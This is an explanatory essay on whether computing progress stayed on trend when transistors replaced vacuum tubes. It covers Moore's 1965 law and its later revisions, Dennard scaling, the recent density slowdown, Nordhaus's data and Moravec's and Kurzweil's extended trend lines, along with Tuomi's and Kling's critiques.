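# Moore's Law and the switch to transistors: did the trend continue, and is that evidence for gradual progress?

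## Tubes, transistors and how to read a trend line

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on an integrated circuit, or chip, doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, described it in 1965. People often use the same name for a broader claim, called the extended trend here, that computing power per dollar has grown exponentially since about 1900, regardless of the underlying hardware. An obvious test of this claim is the decade from about 1955 to 1965, when computer makers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, which work on different physics. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2001) treats the switch as one of several hardware changes during which exponential growth continued and, if anything, sped up. If that is right, the basic component of computers changed around 1960 with little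 effect on the growth curve. Some people take this as evidence for gradualism, the view that technologies usually improve in small steps on the measures people care about, even when the underlying method changes. The argument also appears in debates about how suddenly AI will advance.

### The switching devices

A digital computer represents numbers as patterns of on/off signals and calculates with switching devices, which let some signals turn others on or off. Two switches placed one after the other on a wire let current flow only if both are closed, which gives the logical "and", while two placed side by side let it flow if either is closed, which gives "or". Wiring many of these arrangements together makes circuits that can add, compare and store numbers. A computer's speed depends heavily on how quickly its switches flip, and the size of machine people can afford depends on what each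 switch costs to buy, power and maintain.

The earliest relevant device is the relay, an electromagnet that pulls a metal contact open or shut. Relays came from telegraphy and telephone exchanges. They are slow because the contact has to move. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) puts relay machines at about a thousandth of the speed of ENIAC, the tube computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946.

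A vacuum tube controls current without moving parts. A heated element inside an evacuated bulb gives off electrons, and the voltage on a metal grid either lets them through or holds them back. The drawback is the heating. Tubes took several seconds to warm up, and ENIAC, which had thousands of them, took up 1,000 square feet, according to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999). Heat also makes electronics fail, and Koomey and colleagues call reliability a major issue for tube machines. Designers therefore had a reason to cut power use, and they did so with smaller tubes and lower currents, which also made the machines faster. Tube computers were thus still improving when the transistor arrived.

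A transistor is a piece of semiconductor in which a small signal at one terminal controls a larger current between two others. It needs no heated element or vacuum. Engineers built the first transistor computers with discrete transistors, separate parts that had to be wired together. Bell Labs built an early example, TRADIC, for the US Air Force in 1954. It had about 700 transistors and over 10,000 diodes (parts that pass current in one direction only), and it ran at a million cycles a second on less than 100 watts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*.

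Popular accounts often exaggerate the transistor's advantage by comparing TRADIC, which occupied three cubic feet, with ENIAC, which was eight years older and built for a different purpose. IBM's 608 calculator of 1957 allows a fairer comparison, because it was a transistor version of an earlier tube model. *The IBM 608 Calculator* (da Cruz, 2001) quotes the 608's manual, which gives savings of 50 percent in size and 90 percent in power and heat over a comparable tube machine. These are the manufacturer's figures for its own product.

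In 1955 the transistor was far ahead of the tube on power and size, but worse in other ways. PBS gives its price as $20, compared with $1 for a tube, and adds that TRADIC was not quite as fast as the tube computers of its day. Early transistors were also unreliable. A transistor computer that Manchester University commissioned in April 1955 averaged only an hour and a half between errors, partly because the early batches of transistors were so poor, according to History of Information's *Manchester's Experimental Transistor Computer*.

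That changed quickly. In April 1956 a group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had a transistor computer, the TX-0, running at five million cycles a second. According to History of Information, IBM decided in 1957 to announce no new commercial machines that relied mainly on tubes. The Computer History Museum reports that by 1960 new designs used transistors throughout.

The integrated circuit, which came next, kept the same switching principle but changed the manufacturing. Until then, workers had wired transistors, resistors and other parts together by hand on a circuit board, as the chip-making specialist Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015). An integrated circuit has all of those parts and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Fairchild announced the first silicon one, with four transistors, in 1961. Early chips were more compact than hand-wired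 circuits but much more expensive, and NASA and the US military were almost the only buyers. Moore's Law counts components on a chip, so it doesn't cover the replacement of tubes, because transistors had largely replaced them in new designs before chips existed.

Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* describes the transistor as just the latest version of the on/off switch, while *Are We Waiting for the Next Computational Paradigm?* argues that each new type of switch made new kinds of machine possible, not just faster relays. Both descriptions are fair, and understanding the extended trend requires both. The devices do the same job, so they can all be plotted on one graph, but they do it so differently that a smooth line through them would be surprising.

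### When each device was in use

The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and performance for 253 computing devices and sorted the history into seven stages:

| Stage | Dates of the machines in the study |
|---|---|
| Manual | up to around 1900 |
| Mechanical | about 1623 to 1945 |
| Electromechanical | 1902 to 1950 |
| Relays | 1939 to 1944 |
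| Vacuum tubes | 1942 to 1961 |
| Transistors | 1956 to 1979 |
| Microprocessors | 1971 onwards |

The dates are those of the machines in the data, so the transistor stage starts in 1956 even though prototypes were running by 1953. A microprocessor is a whole processor on one chip. The table has no row for integrated circuits, so the "transistors" row must include computers built from simpler chips as well as those built from discrete transistors.

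The data include both tube and transistor computers from 1956 to 1961, so there is no single year when computers switched to transistors and when we should look for an effect.

### Exponential growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to grow by a factor of two. Koomey and colleagues find, for instance, that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. That is between 22 and 23 doublings in 34 years, or growth by a factor of nearly seven million.

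Numbers like that are hard to read on ordinary graph paper, because fitting the last point on the page leaves everything before the final few years flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. With time on an ordinary horizontal axis, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. Moore's 1965 article used a plot of this kind.

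The slope of the line is the logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. If something goes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ in $t$ years, then

$$g = \frac{\ln(x_2/x_1)}{t}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}.$$

A rate of 0.693 a year is therefore one doubling a year. Economists usually write these rates as percentages, which are easy to mistake for ordinary annual increases. Nordhaus reports a rate of roughly 45 percent a year for the decade after 1945. At that rate, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.45, or about 1.5 years, and the quantity grows by 57 percent each year, because $e^{0.45}$ is about 1.57. Someone who read the 45 percent as an ordinary annual increase would get a doubling time of nearly 1.9 years, and their forecast for twenty years ahead would be too low by a factor of almost five.

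Logarithmic rates are also convenient because they are the same size in both directions. The cost of computation, meaning the inflation-adjusted price of a fixed amount of computing, is the inverse of computing power per dollar. If one falls at a logarithmic 45 percent a year, the other rises at 45 percent a year, and the two graphs are mirror images. In everyday percentages, the same change is a 36 percent fall in cost and a 57 percent rise in computing power per dollar.

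### Jumps and trend breaks

"The trend continued" can mean either that the line did not suddenly shift up or down, or that it kept its slope. A sudden change of level is a jump, while a lasting change of slope is a trend break, whether or not a jump comes with it.

Suppose computing power per dollar stands at 1 in 1950 and doubles every two years, so that it reaches 32 in 1960. A new switching device then arrives. In the jump case, it immediately makes computing eight times cheaper, and then the old pace resumes. In the trend-break case, it brings no immediate gain, but computing power per dollar then doubles every year instead of every two.

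| Year | Neither | Jump only | Trend break only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1960 | 32 | 256 | 32 | 256 |
| 1962 | 64 | 512 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 1966 | 256 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| 1970 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 262,144 |

On a logarithmic graph, the jump appears as a step between two parallel lines, and the trend break appears as a bend. An eightfold jump is three doublings, so it immediately delivers progress that would have taken six years at the old pace, and the lead stays at six years from then on. The trend break gives no lead at first, but its lead grows over time and eventually becomes large.

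In 1966 the two cases give the same number. A historian with data for only 1958 and 1966 could not tell them apart, and would see only that growth had been unusually fast. In practice, adoption is gradual, which makes the cases even harder to distinguish. If buyers move to the new device over five years, the average machine improves very fast throughout that period, without a leap in any single year, and then slows to its old pace. This looks like two trend breaks in opposite directions.

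The scale of the graph could also hide a jump. Nordhaus plots the cost of computation from 1850 to 2010 on an axis that spans fifteen powers of ten. An eightfold jump would take up about a sixteenth of the graph's height, and the points scatter a good deal anyway. It would be easy to miss by eye, even though a customer in 1960 would have considered an eightfold price cut enormous.

AI Impacts and Nordhaus use "discontinuity" differently. *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts' survey of sudden advances across many technologies, uses it for a departure from a past trend. The size of such a jump is usually measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Nordhaus writes of a "discontinuity" around the Second World War, but mainly means that growth became much faster, which is a trend break. His regression fits a line that can bend at set dates but cannot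 step, so it measures changes in slope and cannot record a jump as such.

A new technology could follow any column of the table. A part that is much cheaper on arrival but no easier to improve produces only a jump. If it starts out level with its predecessor but has more room for improvement, it produces only a trend break. The column can also differ between measures of the same machine. A 90 percent cut in power should show up clearly in a graph of computations per kilowatt-hour, while a switch that costs twenty times as much pushes down computations per dollar.

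Whether the switch to transistors was a discontinuity can also depend on the product. In the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion of how suddenly AI might advance, one reader lists the replacement of tubes by transistors in radios as a big discontinuity in price, but gives no prices. Another cites Nordhaus to argue that for computers the rate of progress in computations per dollar was practically unchanged in 1959. That reader was referring to the invention that year of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later filled most chips, and not to the replacement of tubes, although 1959 falls in the middle of that replacement. An unchanged rate would in any case rule out only a change in the trend's slope, and computations per dollar could still have made a one-time jump.

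## What Moore's Law says and how it has held since 1965

### The cheapest number of components

Moore's Law began as an argument about price. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tried to persuade readers of a trade magazine that chips would become the cheapest way to make electronics. Chips were still more expensive than the alternatives, and buyers had a seemingly good reason to think they always would be. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors that factories made worked. Critics reasoned that a chip with eight transistors would have at most a 0.2⁸ chance of working, or about one in 400,000.

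That sum is right only if transistors fail independently, and they don't. A defect in the silicon takes up space, as IEEE Spectrum explains, so one defect can ruin several neighbouring transistors at once. Packing transistors close together therefore does much less harm than you would expect from the multiplication.

Packing components together also saves money. A small piece of silicon in a package costs about the same whether it holds five components or ten, so for simple chips, doubling the count nearly halves the cost per component. Past some point, though, so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest count at 50 components per chip in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

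A toy model (not Moore's) shows why the two changes go together. Suppose a chip costs $C$ to make and package, however many components $n$ it has, and works with probability $e^{-n/k}$, where $k$ is larger when the manufacturing is better. The cost per working component is then

$$c(n) = \frac{C}{n\,e^{-n/k}},$$

which is lowest at $n = k$, where it equals $eC/k$. Better manufacturing raises $k$, so the cheapest chip has more components and each of them costs less. Going from 50 components to 1,000 would cut the cost twentyfold in this model, so Moore's forecast of a tenfold cut was the more cautious one.

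The original law is therefore about the most economical number of components on a chip, not the largest number that can fit. Components include resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors. People later dropped both details, largely because transistors came to dominate chips and are easier to count.

### Five points and a ten-year forecast

The evidence for the yearly doubling was a graph with five points, each an unnamed Fairchild device. *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts* (Laws, 2019) explains how an old sheet of Moore's notepaper helped identify the devices, and EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes each one.

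| Approximate year | Device | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate with three inputs | 7 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register (probably) | 18 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 |
| 1965 | Decade counter, which counts to ten | 58 |

The 1963 entry is an inference. The chip representing that year in a 1967 photograph has 33 components, more than the graph shows for 1963, so Laws looked for a Fairchild chip with about 18. The 1965 device was still in Fairchild's laboratory when Moore drew the graph.

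Going from 1 component to 58 in six years takes 5.9 doublings, or about one a year. The four real chips alone give the same rate, with three doublings in three years, so the slope doesn't depend on including the transistor. Both estimates rest on very little data. In the table, the count grows by a factor of 2.6 in the first year after 1962, then 1.9, then 1.7. This could be read as a slowdown, but the dates are too rough to make much of it.

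Moore extended the doubling line for another ten years and forecast 65,000 components in 1975. Microprocessor Report (2004) objects that 50 components in 1965, doubling every year, would reach 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975, not Moore's 1,000 and 65,000. The mismatch probably arose because the forecasts came from different graphs. Moore took the 1970 figure from a plot of costs. The 1975 figure fits the doubling line if it starts from one transistor in 1959, since sixteen doublings give $2^{16} = 65{,}536$.

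Moore also checked that such a chip was physically reasonable. Existing manufacturing tolerances allowed about 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would need only a quarter of a square inch.

The forecast did well. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, according to IEEE Spectrum. That was half the number forecast, so, at one doubling a year, the industry was a year behind after a decade.

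The path between the endpoints was less regular than the usual graph suggests. In a history of the law, Mollick (2006) points out that Moore's 1975 update includes no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the complexity that was possible. Leaving them out makes sense for a graph of what factories could economically produce, but less so for a record of what customers could buy. Mollick says those chips would have fallen below the line. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two widely read magazine articles without the qualification. Mollick suspects that these articles gave many people the idea of an unbroken trend.

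### The change to two years

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth to three factors. The doublings in this table follow from Moore's multiples.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

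Larger chips and finer lines explain growth by a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to cleverness in using space, as engineers shrank the components and reduced the area used for wiring and for isolating components from one another.

This was the largest of the three factors, and it was about to run out. Intel's newest memory chips were charge-coupled devices, or CCDs, which pass packets of charge along rows of tightly packed electrodes. They had almost no wasted space left, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, the other two factors would have given 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded the loss up to half of all progress and predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

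Moore wrongly expected yearly doubling to continue for a few more years because he knew that Intel had denser CCD memories coming. As he later described, alpha particles from the chips' packaging could wipe out several bits at a time, and Intel abandoned CCD memory after its first product, so growth slowed immediately. Over five years, yearly doubling would have multiplied the number of components per chip by 32, while doubling every two years multiplied it by only 5.7.

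The Computer History Museum's *1965* also attributes the revision to newer data that included more microprocessors, which are less dense than memory chips. If so, part of the slowdown came from a change in the mix of chips Moore was plotting. Either way, the Moore's Law trend broke downward in the mid-1970s, and no change of switching device explains the break.

### The 18-month version

Perhaps the best-known version of the law is that computing performance doubles every 18 months. Moore never said this, and he complained about the misquotation to Gibbs in a 1997 interview, *Gordon E. Moore*. In another interview, with Engineer Live, he said it probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel. Microprocessor Report suggests instead that people split the difference between 12 and 24 months. Moore's account seems likelier, if only because it explains why the 18-month version is about computing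 power, while the 12- and 24-month versions are about components.

It fits the performance of personal computers up to 2009 well, but as a statement about component counts it fails badly. Microprocessor Report starts each version from 50 components in 1965 and works out what a chip should have had in 2004:

| Doubling time | Predicted components in 2004 |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 3.3 billion |
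| 24 months | 37 million |

Intel's Pentium M, an ordinary laptop processor, had 170 million transistors that year, and its $4,226 Itanium 2 had 592 million. The two-year version of Moore's Law gives the figure closest to the Pentium M's, but it is still less than a quarter of the actual count. Growing from 50 components to 170 million in 39 years takes one doubling every 1.8 years.

Koomey and colleagues find the same doubling time of 1.8 years for microprocessors alone from 1971 to 2006. At that rate, transistor counts grew about 700,000-fold in 35 years. Companies had come to plan around the law by then, which probably helped keep the pace steady.

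### Counts, density and waves

A chip can hold more transistors if they are packed more tightly or if the chip is bigger, so transistor count and density (transistors per unit of area) can grow at different rates. Mollick finds that the density of memory chips doubled only about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. IEEE Spectrum gives a doubling time of about 18 months for the number of components on a memory chip. The two figures are compatible if memory chips also doubled in area about every five years.

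Density also grew less smoothly than a fitted line suggests. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found six waves of growth in data from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. Tenfold growth in six years is a doubling every 1.8 years, or every 2.7 years if a three-year pause is included. Data from only part of a wave can therefore overstate the long-run rate or make Moore's Law appear to have ended.

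### Dennard scaling and why it ended

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, later gave rules for doing this, and engineers call the result Dennard scaling.

Suppose a new generation of chips divides every length in a transistor by $\kappa$ and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The transistor's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, also falls by $\kappa$. The energy for one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by $\kappa^3$. Each transistor can switch $\kappa$ times as often, and $\kappa^2$ times as many fit in the same area. The power per unit of area therefore changes by

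$$\underbrace{\kappa^2}_{\text{number of transistors}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{\kappa^3}}_{\text{energy per switch}} \times \underbrace{\kappa}_{\text{switches per second}} = 1.$$

With $\kappa = 1.4$, a typical step, the new chip has twice as many transistors, runs 40 percent faster and gives off no more heat.

The scheme works only while voltage keeps falling. Voltage dropped from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*. By then transistors were leaking current even when switched off, and lower voltages made the leakage worse. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives the practical limits as a supply of about 1 volt and an insulating layer about seven atoms thick between a transistor's control terminal and the silicon.

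If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by $\kappa$, so the heat per unit of area changes by a factor of $\kappa^2$ instead of 1 and doubles with each generation. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) were already working out what further shrinking could achieve at a constant voltage.

In response, chip designers mostly stopped raising clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. The Shape of Code dates the halt to 2007, while Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, dates it to 2004. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only when software can divide up the work.

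The number of components on a chip kept growing in line with Moore's Law despite this, but raw computing power grew more slowly than before. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* describes a more than thousandfold increase from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, followed by a substantial slowdown. So even among chips, the number of components is an unreliable guide to what a computer can do.

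### The recent slowdown in density

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The names used to match a dimension of the transistor. Soft Machines calls the current names a marketing device, so the name "2 nanometres" is not evidence that any part of the chip is that small.

The post instead estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy, by multiplying the minimum spacing between wires by the spacing between neighbouring transistors' control terminals. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and slightly more slowly until 2009. Engineers then kept the trend going for about another decade by turning the transistor's channel on its side, so that it stood up from the chip like a fin and the control terminal could reach more of its surface.

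The rate has dropped considerably since 2020. The 2-nanometre node, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was introducing when the post appeared, replaces the fins with stacks of nanowires, but the levelling off is still marked. Under the industry's 2023 roadmap, manufacturers would stack transistors in pairs around 2031, which would roughly double density once. After that, the plan is for more layers without further shrinking.

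Soft Machines concludes that Moore's Law in the strict sense has run its course, and Fortune (2024) reports that transistor counts no longer double every two years. Density growth has fairly clearly slowed, but whether transistor counts must slow too depends partly on what qualifies as one chip. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI, combines several pieces of silicon in a single package. Counting the whole package keeps the total growing for longer, but departs from Moore's idea of components made together on one piece of silicon.

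### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

The 1965 article was about cost, so the law could fail in its original sense even while transistor counts kept rising. Using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, Constantin argues that this has already happened, with cost per transistor falling until the 28-nanometre node in 2011 and rising since.

Chris Mack gave a different date in IEEE Spectrum in 2015. He wrote that over the previous decade, the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon had risen by about 10 percent a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25 percent a year. Transistors were therefore still getting about 17 percent cheaper each year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). Mack expected their cost to stop falling soon, possibly that year, because printing such fine patterns was becoming so expensive.

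It is hard to say who is right about 2011 to 2015. Mack's rates are averages over a decade, so they could hide a stall in the last few years. Constantin's figures are for individual nodes, which is what the question needs, but their unit is unclear. Constantin gives the cost at the 3-nanometre node as $2.16 per transistor, when Mack put the price of a transistor at around a billionth of a dollar. The $2.16 must be for some very large number of transistors, which Constantin doesn't specify. The series may still be right about the direction of costs, but it is weak evidence for a precise turning point.

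Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's Law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". That condition is much looser than Moore's because it doesn't tie the number of transistors on a chip to the point where each one is cheapest. It still implies that each transistor becomes far cheaper, since a chip with twice as many costs only slightly more.

### The series starts after the switch

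Moore's Law covers only chips, so its record cannot show whether progress continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The earliest point on Moore's graph is already a transistor, from 1959.

Even that point is questionable. In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks calls it a "null data point" because a lone transistor is not an integrated circuit, and he counts only four real data points. Moore argued that it belonged because chip technology started from this type of transistor, which is built flat in the surface of the silicon.

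Moore's Law gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph only because it starts with the technology it describes. If a single transistor counts as a circuit with one component, so does a single vacuum tube or relay. Extending the series back to include them would keep it at 1 for decades, until it started doubling every year after 1959. That would be an extreme trend break, but it would misrepresent the history of computing, since computers improved enormously while their switches still came one to a package.

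To show that exponential growth continued without interruption from vacuum tubes to transistors, one needs a measure that applies to both kinds of machine, usually computing power per dollar.

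## The longer trend line drawn by Moravec and Kurzweil

Much of the data for the extended trend comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wanted to forecast when computers would match the human brain. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimates that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so Moravec puts it at 100 million MIPS. Turning that estimate into a date requires a record, preferably a long one, of how quickly computing power gets cheaper. Moravec's earlier essay from the late 1970s, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested that computers could close a millionfold gap with nervous systems in ten years. That was far too optimistic. By Moravec's later account, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS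 until 1990.

### Rating a tube machine and a transistor machine

Moravec measures a computer's power by how much information it produces each second as it moves from one internal state to the next. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the 2007 study, gives the formula as

$$P = 0.05 \times \frac{6 + \log_2 M + W}{(7\,t_{\text{add}} + t_{\text{mult}})/8}.$$

$M$ is the size of the memory in bits, $W$ is the word length (how many bits the machine handles as one number), and the two times are in seconds. The bottom of the fraction is the average time for one operation if seven out of eight are additions and the eighth is a multiplication. The top is the information in each operation, which consists of $W$ bits for the number, $\log_2 M$ bits for choosing a place in memory, and 6 bits that are presumably for choosing one of 64 instructions.

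Two computers from the German engineer Konrad Zuse's company are convenient to compare because one used tubes, the other transistors, and they cost about the same. The figures are from Nordhaus's appendix.

| | Zuse Z22 | Zuse Z23 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching device | Vacuum tube | Transistor |
| Year | 1957 | 1961 |
| Word length | 38 bits | 40 bits |
| Memory | 952 bits | 10,240 bits |
| Additions per second | 1,700 | 10,000 |
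| Multiplications per second | 100 | 600 |
| Price | $45,000 | $50,000 |

For the two machines, the formula gives

$$P_{\text{Z22}} = 0.05 \times \frac{6 + 9.9 + 38}{(7/1{,}700 + 1/100)/8} \approx 1{,}530,$$

$$P_{\text{Z23}} = 0.05 \times \frac{6 + 13.3 + 40}{(7/10{,}000 + 1/600)/8} \approx 10{,}000.$$

Nordhaus lists 1,550 and 10,000, so the transistor machine is about 6.5 times as powerful. Nearly all of that gain comes from faster arithmetic. The Z23 has eleven times the memory, but each doubling of memory adds only one bit to the numerator, which raises the result by less than 2 percent. Multiplication makes up only one in eight operations, but it is so slow that it accounts for about 70 percent of the average operation time on both machines.

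The appendix lists the same clock speed for both computers, 150,000 cycles a second. If that is right, the Z23 was faster because it did more in each cycle. It needed 15 cycles for an addition, compared with 88 for the Z22. So even in this pair, the gain didn't come simply from transistors switching faster than tubes.

After inflation, computing power per dollar of purchase price rose about 6.2-fold in four years. That is a logarithmic growth rate of 0.45 a year, or a doubling every 1.5 years, which matches the pace that Nordhaus later reported for the decade after 1945. The price of the Z22 is too uncertain, however, to show that the switch to transistors kept computers exactly on trend. Nordhaus notes that two accounts of the price differ by 70,000 Deutschmarks, or roughly $17,000 at the time. Depending on the direction of the error, the doubling time could be anything from 1.3 to 2 years.

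The formula's absolute scale is also unreliable. A million units are supposed to equal 1 MIPS, the rating of a VAX-11/780 minicomputer, yet Nordhaus's table gives the VAX 6.4 million. In a worked example, Nordhaus gets one million units for a machine that makes 20 million additions a second, but the formula gives about 32 million. Errors like these don't affect the comparison between the Z22 and the Z23, because a wrong constant cancels out when both machines are rated with the same formula. They could matter where a dataset switches from one measure to another, as Nordhaus's does for later machines.

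### Moravec's chart

Moravec plotted MIPS per $1,000 for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The chart's caption, in Moravec (1998), *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, reports a thousandfold gain over manual methods from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. That is ten doublings in the first 40 years and twenty in the next 40, so the doubling time fell from four years to two. The curve bends upward on a logarithmic scale, as the paper's title indicates. Moravec therefore did not claim, as some people do, that the extended trend has been one straight line since 1900.

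Moravec's *Power and Presence* gives the same doubling time of two years for the 1950s, the 1960s and the 1970s, so its figures show no break in the trend at the switch to transistors. They also leave little room for a large jump. Doubling every two years gives five doublings in a decade, and an additional eightfold jump would make eight, or one every 15 months. That would fit a two-year doubling time only if Moravec rounded very loosely or progress in the rest of the decade was unusually slow.

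Moravec later changed his reading of the trend. Grace (2015) quotes a 2009 remark by Moravec that reductions in the cost and size of computers had slowed since 1990, the period in which the 1998 chart shows them speeding up. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Kurzweil makes a bolder claim based on fewer machines. His chart shows calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 computers that Kurzweil (2006) calls "famous", beginning with the punched-card equipment that processed the 1890 US census. He divides them into five "paradigms": electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the fifth. The last two both use transistors, so a new paradigm in his sense can be either a new kind of switch or a new way of making an existing kind.

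Kurzweil explained the pattern at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He said that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which it grows exponentially, then slows and levels off. Another paradigm then takes over, and the overall growth continues. Kurzweil thought that there were at least twenty candidates to succeed the chip, and that it was hard to predict which one would.

In Kurzweil's 2000 account, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't shrink them any more, and "at that point, transistors came along". In 2006, Kurzweil said that the shrinking of tubes "hit a wall, but it did not stop the overall progression". Kurzweil added that the end of one paradigm creates research pressure for the next, and that transistors, which until then had a niche use in radio, "were brought over to computers".

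This account is right that designers used smaller tubes, as Koomey and colleagues describe, and that a transistor is not a tiny tube, but it gets the order of events wrong. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, when hardly any electronic computers existed, so tube computers reaching their limits cannot have been the reason for inventing it. The radio story also reverses the order, since prototype transistor computers were running by 1953 and the first transistor radio reached the shops in late 1954.

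The costs of tube computers also show no sign of a limit. In Nordhaus's data, a unit of computing power cost $12.00 in 1996 dollars on EDSAC, a tube computer that Cambridge University built in 1949, and $3.10 on IBM's tube-based 704 of 1956. It cost 39 cents on the US Army's BRLESC of 1961, which Nordhaus also classes as a tube machine. That was less than half the cost on the transistorized Z23 of the same year. BRLESC is a slightly imperfect example because it also contained some transistors, and Nordhaus warns that the classifications after 1960 are approximate. Still, tube computers kept getting cheaper per unit of power for as long as manufacturers made them, and a better technology replaced them before they had clearly reached a limit.

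Kurzweil could drop the claim that the old technology had hit a wall and keep the rest of his argument, because the trend continues as long as a successor arrives in time. The claim matters more for prediction. If exhausting a technology reliably produces a successor, the end of Moore's Law is no reason to expect the longer trend to stop. If the transistor simply happened to be ready early, its history is weak evidence about what happens when a technology reaches its limits with no successor in production.

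The current slowdown is a better test. In 2006, Kurzweil cited an Intel prediction that transistors would be only a few atoms wide by 2022. He expected a sixth paradigm to follow, three-dimensional molecular computing, probably using carbon nanotubes. Density growth has slowed, but no sixth paradigm has taken over yet, and the industry plans to stack silicon transistors.

### Tuomi's critique

The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that people had applied Moore's Law well beyond its original assumptions, turning a point about the cheapest way to make chips into claims about processor speed, the economics of computing and even the development of society. Emerson's *Technological Acceleration* (2003) announced that Kurzweil would defend the "law of accelerating returns" that year in a debate at Stanford with Tuomi and the biologist Michael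 Denton.

Tuomi is clearly right that people stretch Moore's Law, and Kurzweil does so too. His 2006 talk attributes to Moore's Law the claim that information technologies double in power every year, which gets both the quantity and the rate wrong. Kurzweil's defence is that Moore's Law is only the last of the five paradigms, so the longer trend has to be judged on its own data. This is a good but limited answer. Computing power per dollar could still have grown exponentially before chips existed, even though people misuse Moore's Law.

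Tuomi also argues that people have misrepresented the law, and cited it alongside data that contradict it, so often that it must express deep convictions about the nature of progress. This is partly a guess about motives, and a claim can be true even if people believe it for bad reasons. The point about contradictory data is stronger. When the curve isn't straight, Kurzweil says growth is "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself rises. That fits Moravec's upward bend, but it is a stronger claim than steady exponential growth, and any lasting slowdown counts against it. Nordhaus's regressions show one after 1960. A later update to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports another. At the rate seen from about 2011 to 2017, the cheapest hardware would take 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, compared with a little over three years if it doubled every year.

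Tuomi's broadest objection is to determinism. Moore's Law gave people what Tuomi calls a "deceptively exact" way to say that technology develops along a fixed path and that the economy follows. Later it supported the idea that people would buy computers simply because they had become so cheap. Kurzweil's proposed mechanism is the research pressure that builds when a paradigm nears its end. That pressure can explain why people look for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one or that it will improve at the same rate.

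The economist Arnold Kling objects that Kurzweil lists several technologies that might follow the chip but gives no reason to expect any of them to keep to the old pace. Kling adds that economists consider it dangerous to forecast a series from its own past values when the underlying structure is changing. This seems to be the most damaging objection to Kurzweil's forecasts, though it doesn't dispute his historical chart. The extended trend could be accurate up to the present and still be a poor guide to the next change of technology.

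### Which machines, at what price

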